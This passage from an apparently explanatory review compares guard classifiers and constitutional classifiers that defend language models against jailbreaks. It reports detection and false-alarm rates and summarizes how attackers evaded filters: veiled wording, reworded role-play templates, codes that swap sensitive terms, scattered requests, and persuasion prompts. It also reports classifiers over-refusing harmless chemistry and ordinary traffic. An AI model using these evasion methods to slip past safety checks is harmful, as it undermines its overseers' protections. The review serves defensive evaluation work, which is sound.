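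CodeChameleon, whose prompts are not fluent, shows that odd text isn't always easier to catch. Each prompt contains an encoded request and the means of decoding it. A classifier that can't decode the request has only a strange programming exercise to judge. The moderation API flagged 1 to 10% of the prompts, and GradSafe flagged none. InjecGuard, which had learned the style of attacks, flagged all of them for six of the seven targets.

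InjecGuard did worst on readable text, flagging 47% of plain harmful requests but only 11 to 28% of AdvPrompter prompts and 21 to 30% of TAP prompts. Appending a readable suffix thus made a harmful request less likely to be flagged. Among these filters, InjecGuard comes closest to sharing the weakness of perplexity filters, although it was trained on attacks rather than on how probable a text is.

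The tenth attack, Crescendo, spreads the request over several messages, which should make it harder for a prompt classifier to detect. Llama Guard flagged 95 to 96% of Crescendo inputs and the moderation API flagged 76%. These rates seem too high, since for all six filters they are within three points of the rates on plain requests. The simplest explanation is that the filters received the original request instead of the conversation, so the figures are poor evidence about multi-turn attacks.

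### What the filters flagged when nothing was wrong

The 417 harmless requests show what each detection rate cost. The times cover checking both the prompt and the answer.

| Filter | Harmful plain requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Time per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation API | 77% | 5% | 0.46 s |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 s |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 s |
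| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.7 s |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.2 s |

Prompt Guard flagged at least 97% of the prompts for nearly every attack and target, but it also flagged every harmless request, so its detection rates don't show that it can tell attacks from harmless requests. Xin and colleagues still count it among the filters that stop most attacks at the input.

This is probably because they added the "jailbreak" and "injection" scores together and flagged a prompt when the sum reached 0.99. Any instruction is suspicious in a web page or email that a model reads on someone's behalf, but a user's own prompt usually is an instruction, so ordinary requests can get high injection scores. Using the jailbreak score alone might have made the result much better or much worse.

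The other false positive rates come from deliberately difficult harmless prompts, each of which shares its topic with a harmful one. One asks for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved in recent decades, and another asks for a poem about the Holocaust. The rates should be lower on everyday traffic. Some of the labels are also debatable, since the harmless set includes a request for instructions on accessing a cash machine remotely.

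Even these figures are approximate. A chart in the same paper implies false positive rates of about 10% for Llama Guard and 2% for GradSafe, but the table gives 6% and 12%. It is also unclear which version of Llama Guard Xin and colleagues tested. They describe the original, built on Llama 2, but link to Llama Guard 3.

Although o3 had high detection rates, it flagged more than twice as many harmless requests as Llama Guard, took about 250 times as long, and cost almost one cent per sample. Its detection rate was only three points higher than Llama Guard's on the plain requests and 56 points higher on PAIR prompts written against GPT-4o, so it adds protection mainly against disguised requests.

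### Prompts that pass the guard and also work

A prompt that gets past the guard is harmless if the target model refuses it. Xin and colleagues report a "pass rate", the share of attempts that the filter flags neither as a prompt nor as an answer, and compare it with the attack success rate. This comparison can make an attack look more dangerous than it is. On Llama 3.1, 28% of AutoDAN's attempts passed Llama Guard, but AutoDAN obtained harmful answers to only 6% of the requests, so at most 6% of the requests could have led to a harmful answer that also passed the guard.

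For Mistral-7B, the paper's charts separate the prompts that worked from those that didn't, so each cell in the last three columns gives the share of all requests for which the prompt both passed the filter and got a harmful answer. This is the more useful number.

| Attack | Harmful answer, no filter | Passed the moderation API | Passed Llama Guard | Passed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 98% | 28% | 12% | 1% |
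| PAIR | 94% | 27% | 11% | 1% |
| AutoDAN | 90% | 44% | 27% | 0% |
| ReNeLLM | 85% | 53% | 10% | 2% |
| DrAttack | 67% | 38% | 15% | 0% |
| DeepInception | 62% | 15% | 8% | 0% |
| CodeChameleon | 42% | 40% | 18% | 0% |

Llama Guard alone, reading only the prompt, cut TAP's success on Mistral-7B from 98% to 12%, a larger reduction than paraphrasing or SmoothLLM achieved against PAIR on Vicuna. But Mistral-7B rarely refuses, and Xin and colleagues don't report how often it answers harmful requests without an attack. It might have given many of the harmful answers to the plain requests too.

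Llama Guard flagged DrAttack and CodeChameleon prompts more often when they worked on Mistral than when they failed. The rates were 78% and 42% for DrAttack, and 57% and 33% for CodeChameleon. If an attack garbles a request so badly that neither model can interpret it, the prompt passes the guard but produces nothing useful.

The filters also classified Vicuna-7B's answers. The table shows the share that each filter flagged and the share that GPT-4 judged harmful.

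| Attack | Harmful, according to the judge | Moderation API | Llama Guard | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 88% | 50% | 83% | 94% |
| TAP | 88% | 36% | 70% | 96% |
| PAIR | 73% | 30% | 79% | 82% |
| DeepInception | 62% | 19% | 53% | 96% |
| AdvPrompter | 49% | 33% | 51% | 71% |
| CodeChameleon | 12% | 19% | 43% | 63% |

These are shares of all answers, including refusals, so a rate below 100% isn't necessarily a failure. Still, the moderation API must have missed at least 52 of every 88 harmful answers to TAP. In contrast, o3 flagged 96% of the answers to DeepInception, although the judge found only 62% harmful. Some of the extra flags may be for partly harmful answers that fell short of the judge's top score, and some may be false alarms.

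Some of the pass rates in the paper are impossible. For ReNeLLM against GPT-4-Turbo, the paper reports that Llama Guard detected 92% of the prompts and 90% of the answers, but gives a pass rate of 21%. If the filter flags 92% of the prompts, at most 8% can pass. Several other entries have the same inconsistency. The broad pattern holds across most of the target models, but no single entry is reliable enough to support a conclusion.

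### Newly written prompts

All ten attacks were public before this test, and guard developers can train on public attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tried to measure how much this matters. He ran ten open guard models on about 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones he wrote. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as research or business.

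Qwen3Guard-8B, from Alibaba, had the best accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but scored only 33.8% on the new ones. Charts in the paper compare 91% with 24%, but those figures come from different models. On the new prompts, Nemotron-Safety-8B, from NVIDIA, scored 24.1% and Llama Guard 3 8B scored 24.8%.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for this comparison, because it counts letting a harmless prompt through as correct, and the public set contains some 500 harmless prompts while the new set has only ten. Young also gives each model's detection rate over all 935 harmful prompts. The detection rate for the harmful prompts in each set can be worked out from this, but only as a range, because it is unknown how many of the new set's ten harmless prompts each model classified correctly.

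| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts flagged, public | Harmful prompts flagged, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 18–26% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

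The fall is real and large for the three strongest guard models. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups, so its apparent drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the harmless prompts in the public set.

Llama Guard flagged 96% of plain requests in Xin and colleagues' tests, and its poor result here may be partly due to Young's prompts and setup. Most of his public prompts are jailbreaks collected from the web. Some of these only set up a persona and contain no harmful request, so a content classifier would be right to pass them. Young also gave the models his own system prompts and extracted their verdicts with a set of rules, which may have suited some models better than others. The accuracy of ShieldGemma-2B, a small guard model from Google, ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven prompt formats.

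The labels on the new prompts are also questionable. One example in the paper asks which security mechanisms protect against social engineering. Many people would consider that a fair question, so a guard model that allows it isn't obviously wrong. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points either way, far too small to explain the gap for Qwen3Guard, but some of that gap could reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. Young says he can't tell whether the models had memorized public prompts or the new ones were simply different.

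Guard models built from chat models can also fail in a way specific to them, by writing a long conversational reply instead of a verdict. In one evaluation, Nemotron-Safety-8B did this for 13.6% of the prompts and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B for 11.1%. Some of these replies contained the harmful material requested. A provider can limit the damage by never showing the guard's output to users and by blocking any prompt for which the guard doesn't return a valid label.

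### The same requests in different words

Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, used a cleaner design that presented the same 100 harmful requests in plain and altered forms. They tested 13 guard models and two versions of a general model, with 100 harmless requests as a control.

One alteration was to rewrite each request by hand as a "veiled expression", which conveys the same meaning through euphemism or indirect language. Only the wording changed, with no added scenario or instructions and no search. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 1% of the plain requests and 32% of the veiled ones. With a single typo in each keyword, it missed 6% to 13%, depending on the kind of typo. Both results suggest that the model relies heavily on particular words.

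In the most revealing test, Bassani and Sanchez placed the requests inside DeepInception's published template, using five fictional scenes, and then inside a reworded template with the same logic. In the last two columns, a request counts as missed if it got past the guard in at least one scene.

| Guard model | Plain, missed | Veiled, missed | Published template, missed | Reworded template, missed |
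|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3 2B | 1% | 3% | 0% | 98% |
| Granite Guardian 3 8B | 0% | 7% | 0% | 29% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 1% | 32% | 15% | 68% |
| MD-Judge | 3% | 39% | 70% | 85% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 28% | 49% | 33% | 80% |

Granite Guardian, from IBM, seemed immune to the attack until the wording changed. As a control, Bassani and Sanchez put harmless requests into the published template, and Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged every one of them in all five scenes. It had apparently learned to recognize the template rather than the harmful request inside it. The evidence for this is weaker for ShieldGemma, which flagged none of the harmless requests. The reworded template may also simply hide harmful requests better, since it raised the miss rate even for models that had often missed them in the original template.

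Results were similar for publicly circulated role-play templates. MD-Judge, a guard model from academic researchers, caught every harmful request in all 84 templates, but it also flagged 89% of the harmless requests placed in them. Llama Guard 3 8B flagged only 8% of those harmless requests and missed 10% of the harmful ones on average. Each of the 100 harmful requests got past it in at least one template, so an attacker who tried all 84 would always have succeeded against the guard, though the target model might still have refused.

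The harmful requests in this test were blatant, and Bassani and Sanchez warn that guard models would probably miss subtler ones more often. They therefore treat the results as evidence of a model's weaknesses but not of its general robustness.

### Training for consistent verdicts

A developer can train a guard model to give the same verdict when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) did this in *Guarding the Meaning* for guard models that judge answers. They didn't test attack prompts, but the method needs only a text and a way to reword it, so a developer could try it on prompts too.

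They start with an answer and have a small language model write several paraphrases. The same model then discards those that changed the meaning. The guard model gives each remaining version a score pᵢ between 0 and 1, where 1 means safe. From these scores they compute one target p̂ for the whole set, and training reduces the average distance from it:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ |pᵢ − p̂|.

Training uses no human labels, so it depends on choosing a sensible target score. Suppose five versions of one answer score 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95. Scores below 0.50 mean unsafe, so three versions are classified as unsafe and two as safe. The mean is 0.50, on the boundary, because the two high scores pull it up. Instead of using the mean, Pinneri and Louizos check whether the scores have a long tail on one side. Here the tail is on the safe side, so they take the 25th percentile, 0.25, and train all five versions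 toward "unsafe". They take the 75th percentile when the tail is on the unsafe side and the 40th when there is no clear tail.

The choice matters because a guard model can be perfectly consistent and still useless, for example by approving everything. Training toward the mean often produced the fewest changed verdicts, but it did so by pushing scores toward "safe", and accuracy fell.

The main measure is the label flip rate, the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase changes the verdict. The table gives the results with the tail-sensitive target, along with accuracy on BeaverTails, a set of answers that people labeled safe or unsafe.

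| Guard model | Flip rate, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 44.5% → 24.7% | 72.5% → 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 50.9% → 18.2% | 68.7% → 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 27.9% → 9.1% | 80.8% → 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 28.4% → 15.2% | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 29.8% → 15.7% | 47.7% → 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35.0% → 6.5% | 48.0% → 49.1% |

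The flip rates fell by 58% on average, and accuracy mostly rose a little. Pinneri and Louizos calculate each flip rate as the unweighted average of the rates for three groups of answers: confidently unsafe, ambiguous and confidently safe. For Llama Guard 3 8B, these were 50%, 83% and 0.25% before training, so the average of 44.5% doesn't mean that nearly half of all answers changed label. If most answers fall in the last group, very few of them flipped. The 50% is still worrying, because it counts answers that the model confidently called unsafe and then approved when they were reworded.

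Training made the two guard models somewhat less likely to drop an "unsafe" verdict when an answer was rewritten in a style absent from training, but more prone to false alarms. Pinneri and Louizos tested this with answers rewritten as Shakespearean English, legal prose, melodrama and pirate talk. For Llama Guard 3 8B, training lowered the flip rate on confidently unsafe answers from 58% to 37% but raised it on confidently safe answers from 6% to 10%. For Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 20% to 17% on unsafe answers and rose from 19% to 27% on safe ones.

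A neutral paraphraser is also a weaker test than a rewriting attack such as PAIR, which may find wordings that no paraphraser would have produced for the training set.

### Guard models from 2026

Newer guard models score much higher on attack benchmarks than Llama Guard. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report from Alibaba-AAIG, introduces a guard model in two sizes, 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The model takes a prompt, an answer or both, and its first output token labels the text as safe or as belonging to one of 28 risk categories. The probability of that token serves as a confidence score, and a provider can set a separate blocking threshold for each category. The model can then write an explanation if the provider wants one.

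The model gives its verdict before its explanation, although the report calls the design "reasoning-centric". The explanation therefore can't change the verdict when the model runs, unlike with o3, which reasons before it answers. The model's developers argue that learning to justify verdicts improves them. They trained it on 2.8 million examples that larger language models had labeled and checked.

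The guard models were compared by F1, which combines precision P (the share of flagged prompts that are really harmful) with recall R (the share of harmful prompts that are flagged): F1 = 2PR / (P + R). With P and R as percentages, the best possible score is 100.

| Guard model | StrongREJECT | BreakShell | S-Eval attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.3 | 97.6 |
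| YuFeng-XGuard 0.6B | 99.7 | 97.6 | 94.4 | 97.2 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 99.7 | 97.5 | 85.5 | 94.2 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 99.8 | 95.2 | 85.9 | 93.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 99.2 | 91.4 | 86.7 | 92.4 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 99.0 | 68.2 | 68.5 | 78.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 98.5 | 71.6 | 61.7 | 77.3 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 95.3 | 61.4 | 60.6 | 72.4 |

F1 can make a detection rate look higher than it is. If a benchmark contains only attacks, precision is always perfect, so F1 equals 2R / (1 + R), where R is the detection rate. An F1 of 61.7 then corresponds to a detection rate of about 45%, and an F1 of 94.3 to about 89%.

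The ranking also favors YuFeng-XGuard, which has links to two of the three benchmarks. BreakShell comes from Alibaba, the model's developer, and the S-Eval dataset was a main source of the model's training data. The models score about the same on StrongREJECT, the only benchmark without such a link. The small version of YuFeng-XGuard does as well as the one with 13 times as many parameters, which hints that familiarity with this kind of prompt matters more than a deeper understanding of it. None of these benchmarks repeats Young's test with newly written prompts, on which Qwen3Guard did worse than both WildGuard and Granite Guardian 3.3.

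A guard model can score higher on attacks just by being stricter. Switching Qwen3Guard from its loose setting to its strict one raised its average score on attacks from 78.6 to 93.7. The switch also lowered its score on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with users, from 81.3 to 63.7, presumably because the model flagged many more harmless messages.

A different approach does without a separate guard model. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, read the internal state of the target model while it processes the prompt. At each layer of the network, they find the direction that best separates harmful from harmless training prompts, and measure how closely a new prompt's state hₗ points along that direction vₗ:

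pₗ = (hₗ · vₗ) / (‖hₗ‖ ‖vₗ‖).

They found that this value starts near zero and climbs steadily through the layers for harmful prompts, while for harmless prompts it stays flat or wavers. Their detector, HERALD, summarizes the curve in seven numbers, such as its final height and the layer at which it starts to rise, and a tiny classifier uses them to judge the prompt. This adds almost no computation, since the target model has to process the prompt anyway. But HERALD requires access to the model's internals and can be used only before the model has refused or answered.

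On WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, HERALD reached an F1 of 98.4 with OLMo2-7B as the target model, while the best of four guard models reached 96.9. With the other three target models, HERALD scored between 92.1 and 95.8, below the two best guards. These scores, from Mohammad and Bayazıt's own table, contradict their claim that HERALD beat all four guards on WildJailbreak with every target model. They identify the guards only as A to D, so readers can't tell whether the comparison included the strongest ones available. On ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation benchmark, the best guard model did better than HERALD with every target model.

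## Classifiers that also check the answer

A rewriting attack can disguise a harmful request in many ways, but it succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer. A classifier that reads the answer can look for the harmful content itself. Some classifiers read only the answer, while others also read the prompt. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) defines an "output guard" as the second kind.

### Why the wording of the prompt matters less

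The simplest case is a model that must not reveal certain secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several ways to protect them. A plain text search of each answer for the known secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defense eventually failed. According to the paper, this is because attackers can phrase a request in unlimited ways, but the list of secrets is short. A text search also doesn't follow instructions, so nothing in the prompt changes its result.

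No such list exists for harmful advice. The same instructions can be worded in many ways, so the check needs a classifier that recognizes their meaning, and the classifier will sometimes be wrong. The attacker also has some influence over the form of the answer, since a model usually writes a story when the prompt asks for one.

Checking the answer with an ordinary classifier may therefore achieve little. In *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025), PAIR still succeeded more than half the time when OpenAI's moderation API checked both the prompt and the answer. This fits Xin and colleagues' finding that the API missed most of the harmful answers to TAP's prompts.

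### What an answer check can miss

Suppose the library chatbot from the erase-and-check example, which must not give away the endings of novels, replies "The gardener." This gives away the ending only if the user asked who the murderer is. A user could also set up a code in which each color stands for a character, so that the answer mentions only colors. Or the user could ask twenty yes-or-no questions, so that no single answer reveals the murderer.

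Attackers have used the first two methods on real systems. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers got a model to replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, which made some answers impossible to interpret without the prompt. Testers also scattered a request across harmless text and had the model answer in an altered format.

Such disguises make the model's task harder. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. But working in code is becoming less of an obstacle as models get stronger. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that jailbreaks, most of which used codes, reduced the performance of the small Claude Haiku 4.5 by an average of 33.1% and that of the stronger Opus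 4.6 by only 7.7%.

### Training classifiers from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers that Anthropic trained to protect its Claude models. One checks the prompt and the other checks the answer. Both target a narrow range of severe harms, mainly assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Training starts with a "constitution", a written list of what the classifiers should block and allow. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while school chemistry and common medications are among the harmless ones. A "helpful-only" model, which was not trained to refuse, writes prompts and answers for each category.

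The developers then vary these examples by translating them, having a language model paraphrase them, and putting them into known jailbreak styles, sometimes several at once. This trains the classifiers to recognize a request when its wording changes. Pinneri and Louizos trained guard models on paraphrases with a similar aim, but Anthropic's training data also includes attacks.

The harmless categories matter as much as the harmful ones. Adding training examples for the harmless categories improved robustness by more than 40%. Sharma and colleagues think these examples give the classifiers a clearer boundary, which would let them block more attacks at the same false positive rate.

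The input classifier also learns to block prompts that try to set up a code, whatever the code is for. This covers a weakness of the output classifier, which has no access to the exchange that set up the code.

### Scoring the answer as it appears

Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a classifier that checked only finished answers would delay their display. Anthropic's output classifier instead estimates, after each token, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer.

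During training, the estimate after token t is

pₜ = (1 − ω) σ(zₜ) + ω max σ(zₛ), with the maximum over all tokens s up to t,

where zₜ is the classifier's raw score and σ converts it to a probability. The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. At first, each token has its own score, which makes learning stable. Later, only the highest score so far counts, which matches how the system works in use. If successive scores are 0.02, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20 and the threshold is 0.50, the system stops at the third token, and the low fourth score makes no difference.

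By the time an output classifier stops an answer, the user may already have seen something harmful. Sharma and colleagues checked this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. In 1.17% of the attempts, the output classifier stopped the answer too late. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker might also piece together the openings of several stopped answers.

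### The automated test

For the automated test, Sharma and colleagues trained both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and used them to guard the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They combined published attacks, new ones from internal testing, codes, translations and rewordings, all aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. They kept only prompts that got a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. The main results come from 5,681 attempts that used attack styles absent from the training data.

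The classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to less than 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is about 19 more refusals. They increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

These results don't show how well the classifiers handle fluent jailbreaks in particular, because the set mixes readable prompts with coded ones. Sharma and colleagues also chose the blocking thresholds partly by how many attacks in their jailbreak collection the classifiers caught, so the classifiers may do somewhat worse on new attacks.

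Refusals were much more common in chemistry. The classifiers flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and 26% of the harder ones in GPQA. Among 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations with real users, they blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude refused. Larger classifiers made fewer of these errors at the same level of robustness, so the errors seem to occur partly because the classifiers handle difficult chemistry poorly.

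### What human attackers achieved

Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype. They offered up to $15,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about weapons, and each answer needed at least half the detail that a helpful-only model gives.

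None of the 113 submitted reports succeeded on all ten, though nine succeeded on more than six. When full detail was required, none succeeded on more than five.

The most successful reports relied mainly on rewording the question so that it seemed innocent and on asking for very long answers, which earned points on the grading checklist through sheer volume. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attackers mostly exploited the grading and that many of the answers were much less useful than their scores indicate.

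That may be true of the long answers, but the reworded questions are more worrying. A question about a general technique can get an honest, harmless-looking answer that becomes harmful when someone applies it to a dangerous material. The chatbot's reply about the gardener has the same problem, but here the missing context may be only in the attacker's mind, so even a classifier that reads both the prompt and the answer might have nothing to detect.

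The prototype used in the human test also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The 0.38-point rise in refusals was measured on a different system, so neither result shows that one system can resist determined attackers while refusing very few ordinary requests. An improved version for the same range of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic and did better on replayed prompts from the human test, but the attackers had written those prompts to beat the prototype.

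Sharma and colleagues estimate how much partial protection would hinder a project with many steps. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. They also assume that the attacker gets full detail for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest, so the average chance per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. Over 50 steps, the chance of completing the project falls from about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) to about two in a million (0.77⁵⁰).

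This calculation treats the steps as independent and every failure as final. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could often recover by asking further questions. An attacker who splits a project into many harmless-looking questions might also get full detail more often than estimated.

### Judging the prompt and answer together

In the successor system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the prompt and then the answer as the model writes it. Because it reads the answer together with the prompt, it can detect when an innocent word in the answer stands for something dangerous in the prompt.

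The developers built this system in stages and had people attack each version. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks | Queries by attackers | Serious jailbreaks per million queries | Compute (older design = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
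|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Reading the prompt and answer together seems to have halved the rate of serious jailbreaks, but the counts are small. If the first two systems were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favorable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time. Together, the three newer systems had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 queries. If they were as vulnerable as the older design, a gap that large would occur less than 5% of the time. Even this comparison is rough, because Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and replaced four of the eight questions for the last two systems. The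 rate also depends on how many queries an attacker sends while working out each idea.

The older design did worse here than the prototype had in the first human test. Four jailbreaks got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail, after an average of 27 hours of work. This suggests that the prototype's success depended partly on how much it refused, although the questions and the guarded models also differed.

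The exchange classifier had one such jailbreak, which took 100 hours to find. Attackers in the reward program found none against the last two systems. However, experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The exchange classifier also has a disadvantage, because the attacker writes part of its input. McKenzie and colleagues hid the prompt from their output classifiers so that text that fooled the input classifier wouldn't fool them too. An output classifier that sees only the answer is harder for the attacker to influence, but it can't use the prompt to decode the answer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a provider could run both kinds, though they tested the exchange classifier alone.

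### Making the check cheap

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older design because a larger model now read every answer. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute by having a small classifier screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier can be much less accurate because its false alarms don't cause refusals by themselves.

In the production system, the first check is a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of the numbers inside the target model as it writes:

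p = σ(W · ψₜ + b).

Here ψₜ is the model's internal state at token t, and training sets the weights W and the constant b. The probe adds almost no computation, like Mohammad and Bayazıt's HERALD, but unlike HERALD it also works while the model is answering. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

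Training a probe to judge unfinished answers is awkward, because a harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same paragraph. If every token counted equally in training, the probe would learn to call that paragraph 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give the error at token t the weight

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ), summed over the tokens s,

where z̄ₜ is the average of the last 16 scores and τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. Passages that look harmful dominate the training, so a harmless opening barely counts. Averaging the scores also keeps a single odd token from triggering an alarm.

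On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, the best probe let 1.4% of the attacks succeed, almost as few as a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two made different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. The production system sends about 5.5% of traffic on for a further check, which decides each case by a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the classifier's (45%).

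Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, of which it would have refused 0.05%. They compare this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but that figure came from a different system and sample. The Cunningham group's own version of the older design refused 0.073%, so the new design seems to have contributed only a small part of the drop. The new design reduced compute much more clearly, to about 3.5% of what the older design used.

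### An open pipeline against persuasion

Anthropic's classifiers aren't public, so McKenzie and colleagues built similar systems from openly available models. Each had an input classifier, the target model Qwen3-14B and an output classifier that received the complete answer without the prompt. They counted an attack as successful only if the judge gave the answer the highest harm score.

The main fluent attack was the persuasion attack PAP. According to *STACK* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, GPT-4 wrote the prompts using the five most successful techniques, and each request got 40 tries. McKenzie and colleagues didn't adapt the prompts to the classifiers.

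PAP got past every existing guard model tested, including WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and 4, and ShieldGemma. The strongest defense was Gemma 2, a general model prompted with instructions and a few worked examples instead of being specially trained. With Gemma 2 as both the input and output classifier, PAP's success rate was 0% on ClearHarm, a set of unambiguously harmful requests for help with weapons.

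PAP did better on StrongREJECT, a broader set that includes many requests with both harmful and legitimate uses. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that persuasion makes these requests look harmless and also leads the model to phrase its answer as ethical advice. If so, the prompt's wording can affect a classifier that reads only the answer.

These results also depend on frequent refusals. McKenzie and colleagues set every system to refuse 15% of a collection of harmless queries, a rate they consider impractically high. The collection includes queries that models often refuse by mistake, so the rate on everyday traffic could be lower. Some of the existing guard models may also have done worse because their developers designed them to read the prompt and answer together, and here the prompt was blank.

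The paper's own stronger attack, which targets the parts of the system one after another, succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm requests against the Gemma 2 version.

### Reading the answer or better training

Both the answer check and the varied training data could explain why Anthropic's system did so well. Sharma and colleagues made a partial comparison using a random tenth of the prompts from their human test.

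| System | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 16% |
| Model with refusal training | 14% |
| With the input classifier added | 2% |
| With both classifiers | 0.5% |

The rate is low even for the helpful-only model, probably because attackers changed their questions so much that the answers no longer served the original purpose. The input classifier accounted for most of the reduction, lowering the rate by 12 percentage points. The output classifier then stopped three-quarters of the remaining attacks. But Sharma and colleagues give no result for the output classifier alone, which might have caught many of the attacks that the input classifier stopped first.

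Classifiers in the same positions performed very differently depending on their training. Sharma and colleagues also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an untrained classifier for both prompts and answers, with only instructions or up to 32 examples. It was less robust than the trained classifiers and refused more ordinary requests, even though they were built from a smaller model. It also cost more. Adding more kinds of rewording and more attack styles to the training data generally improved both the input and output classifiers.

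In the open pipeline, McKenzie and colleagues only prompted Gemma 2, but it did better than ShieldGemma, which was trained from the same model. Special training evidently isn't enough if it covers the wrong harms or too little variety.

The best evidence for checking the answer comes from unfamiliar attacks. Sharma and colleagues found that their output classifier did better on attack styles missing from the training data than on familiar ones. They point out that a new kind of prompt doesn't necessarily produce a new kind of answer, so the answers were often similar to those in the training data. Many of these attacks also weakened the model, and its odd answers may have been easier to catch.

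The exchange classifier is a second clue. Cunningham and colleagues used their ordinary input classifier for it without any new training, so any gain over the older design can't come from training data made for exchanges. It could still come from using a larger model to read the answers, or from changing the guarded model from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4. A cleaner test would train one output classifier with reworded examples and another without them, then run each alone on the same fluent jailbreaks.

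## Common tests, false alarms and attackers who adapt

Results are hard to compare across papers because they use different target models, harmful requests and judges. Two studies from 2025 each tested one set of attacks against many defenses. In both, a perplexity filter did almost nothing against readable prompts, and the other defenses worked far more often against some fluent attacks than against others.

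### Nine attacks on Llama-3-8B

Wang and colleagues put nine kinds of defense around Llama-3-8B and attacked it in nine ways. They measured security by the ASR and the pass guardrail rate (the share of attacks that a defense doesn't flag), efficiency by the added delay and memory, and usefulness by the false positive rate. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

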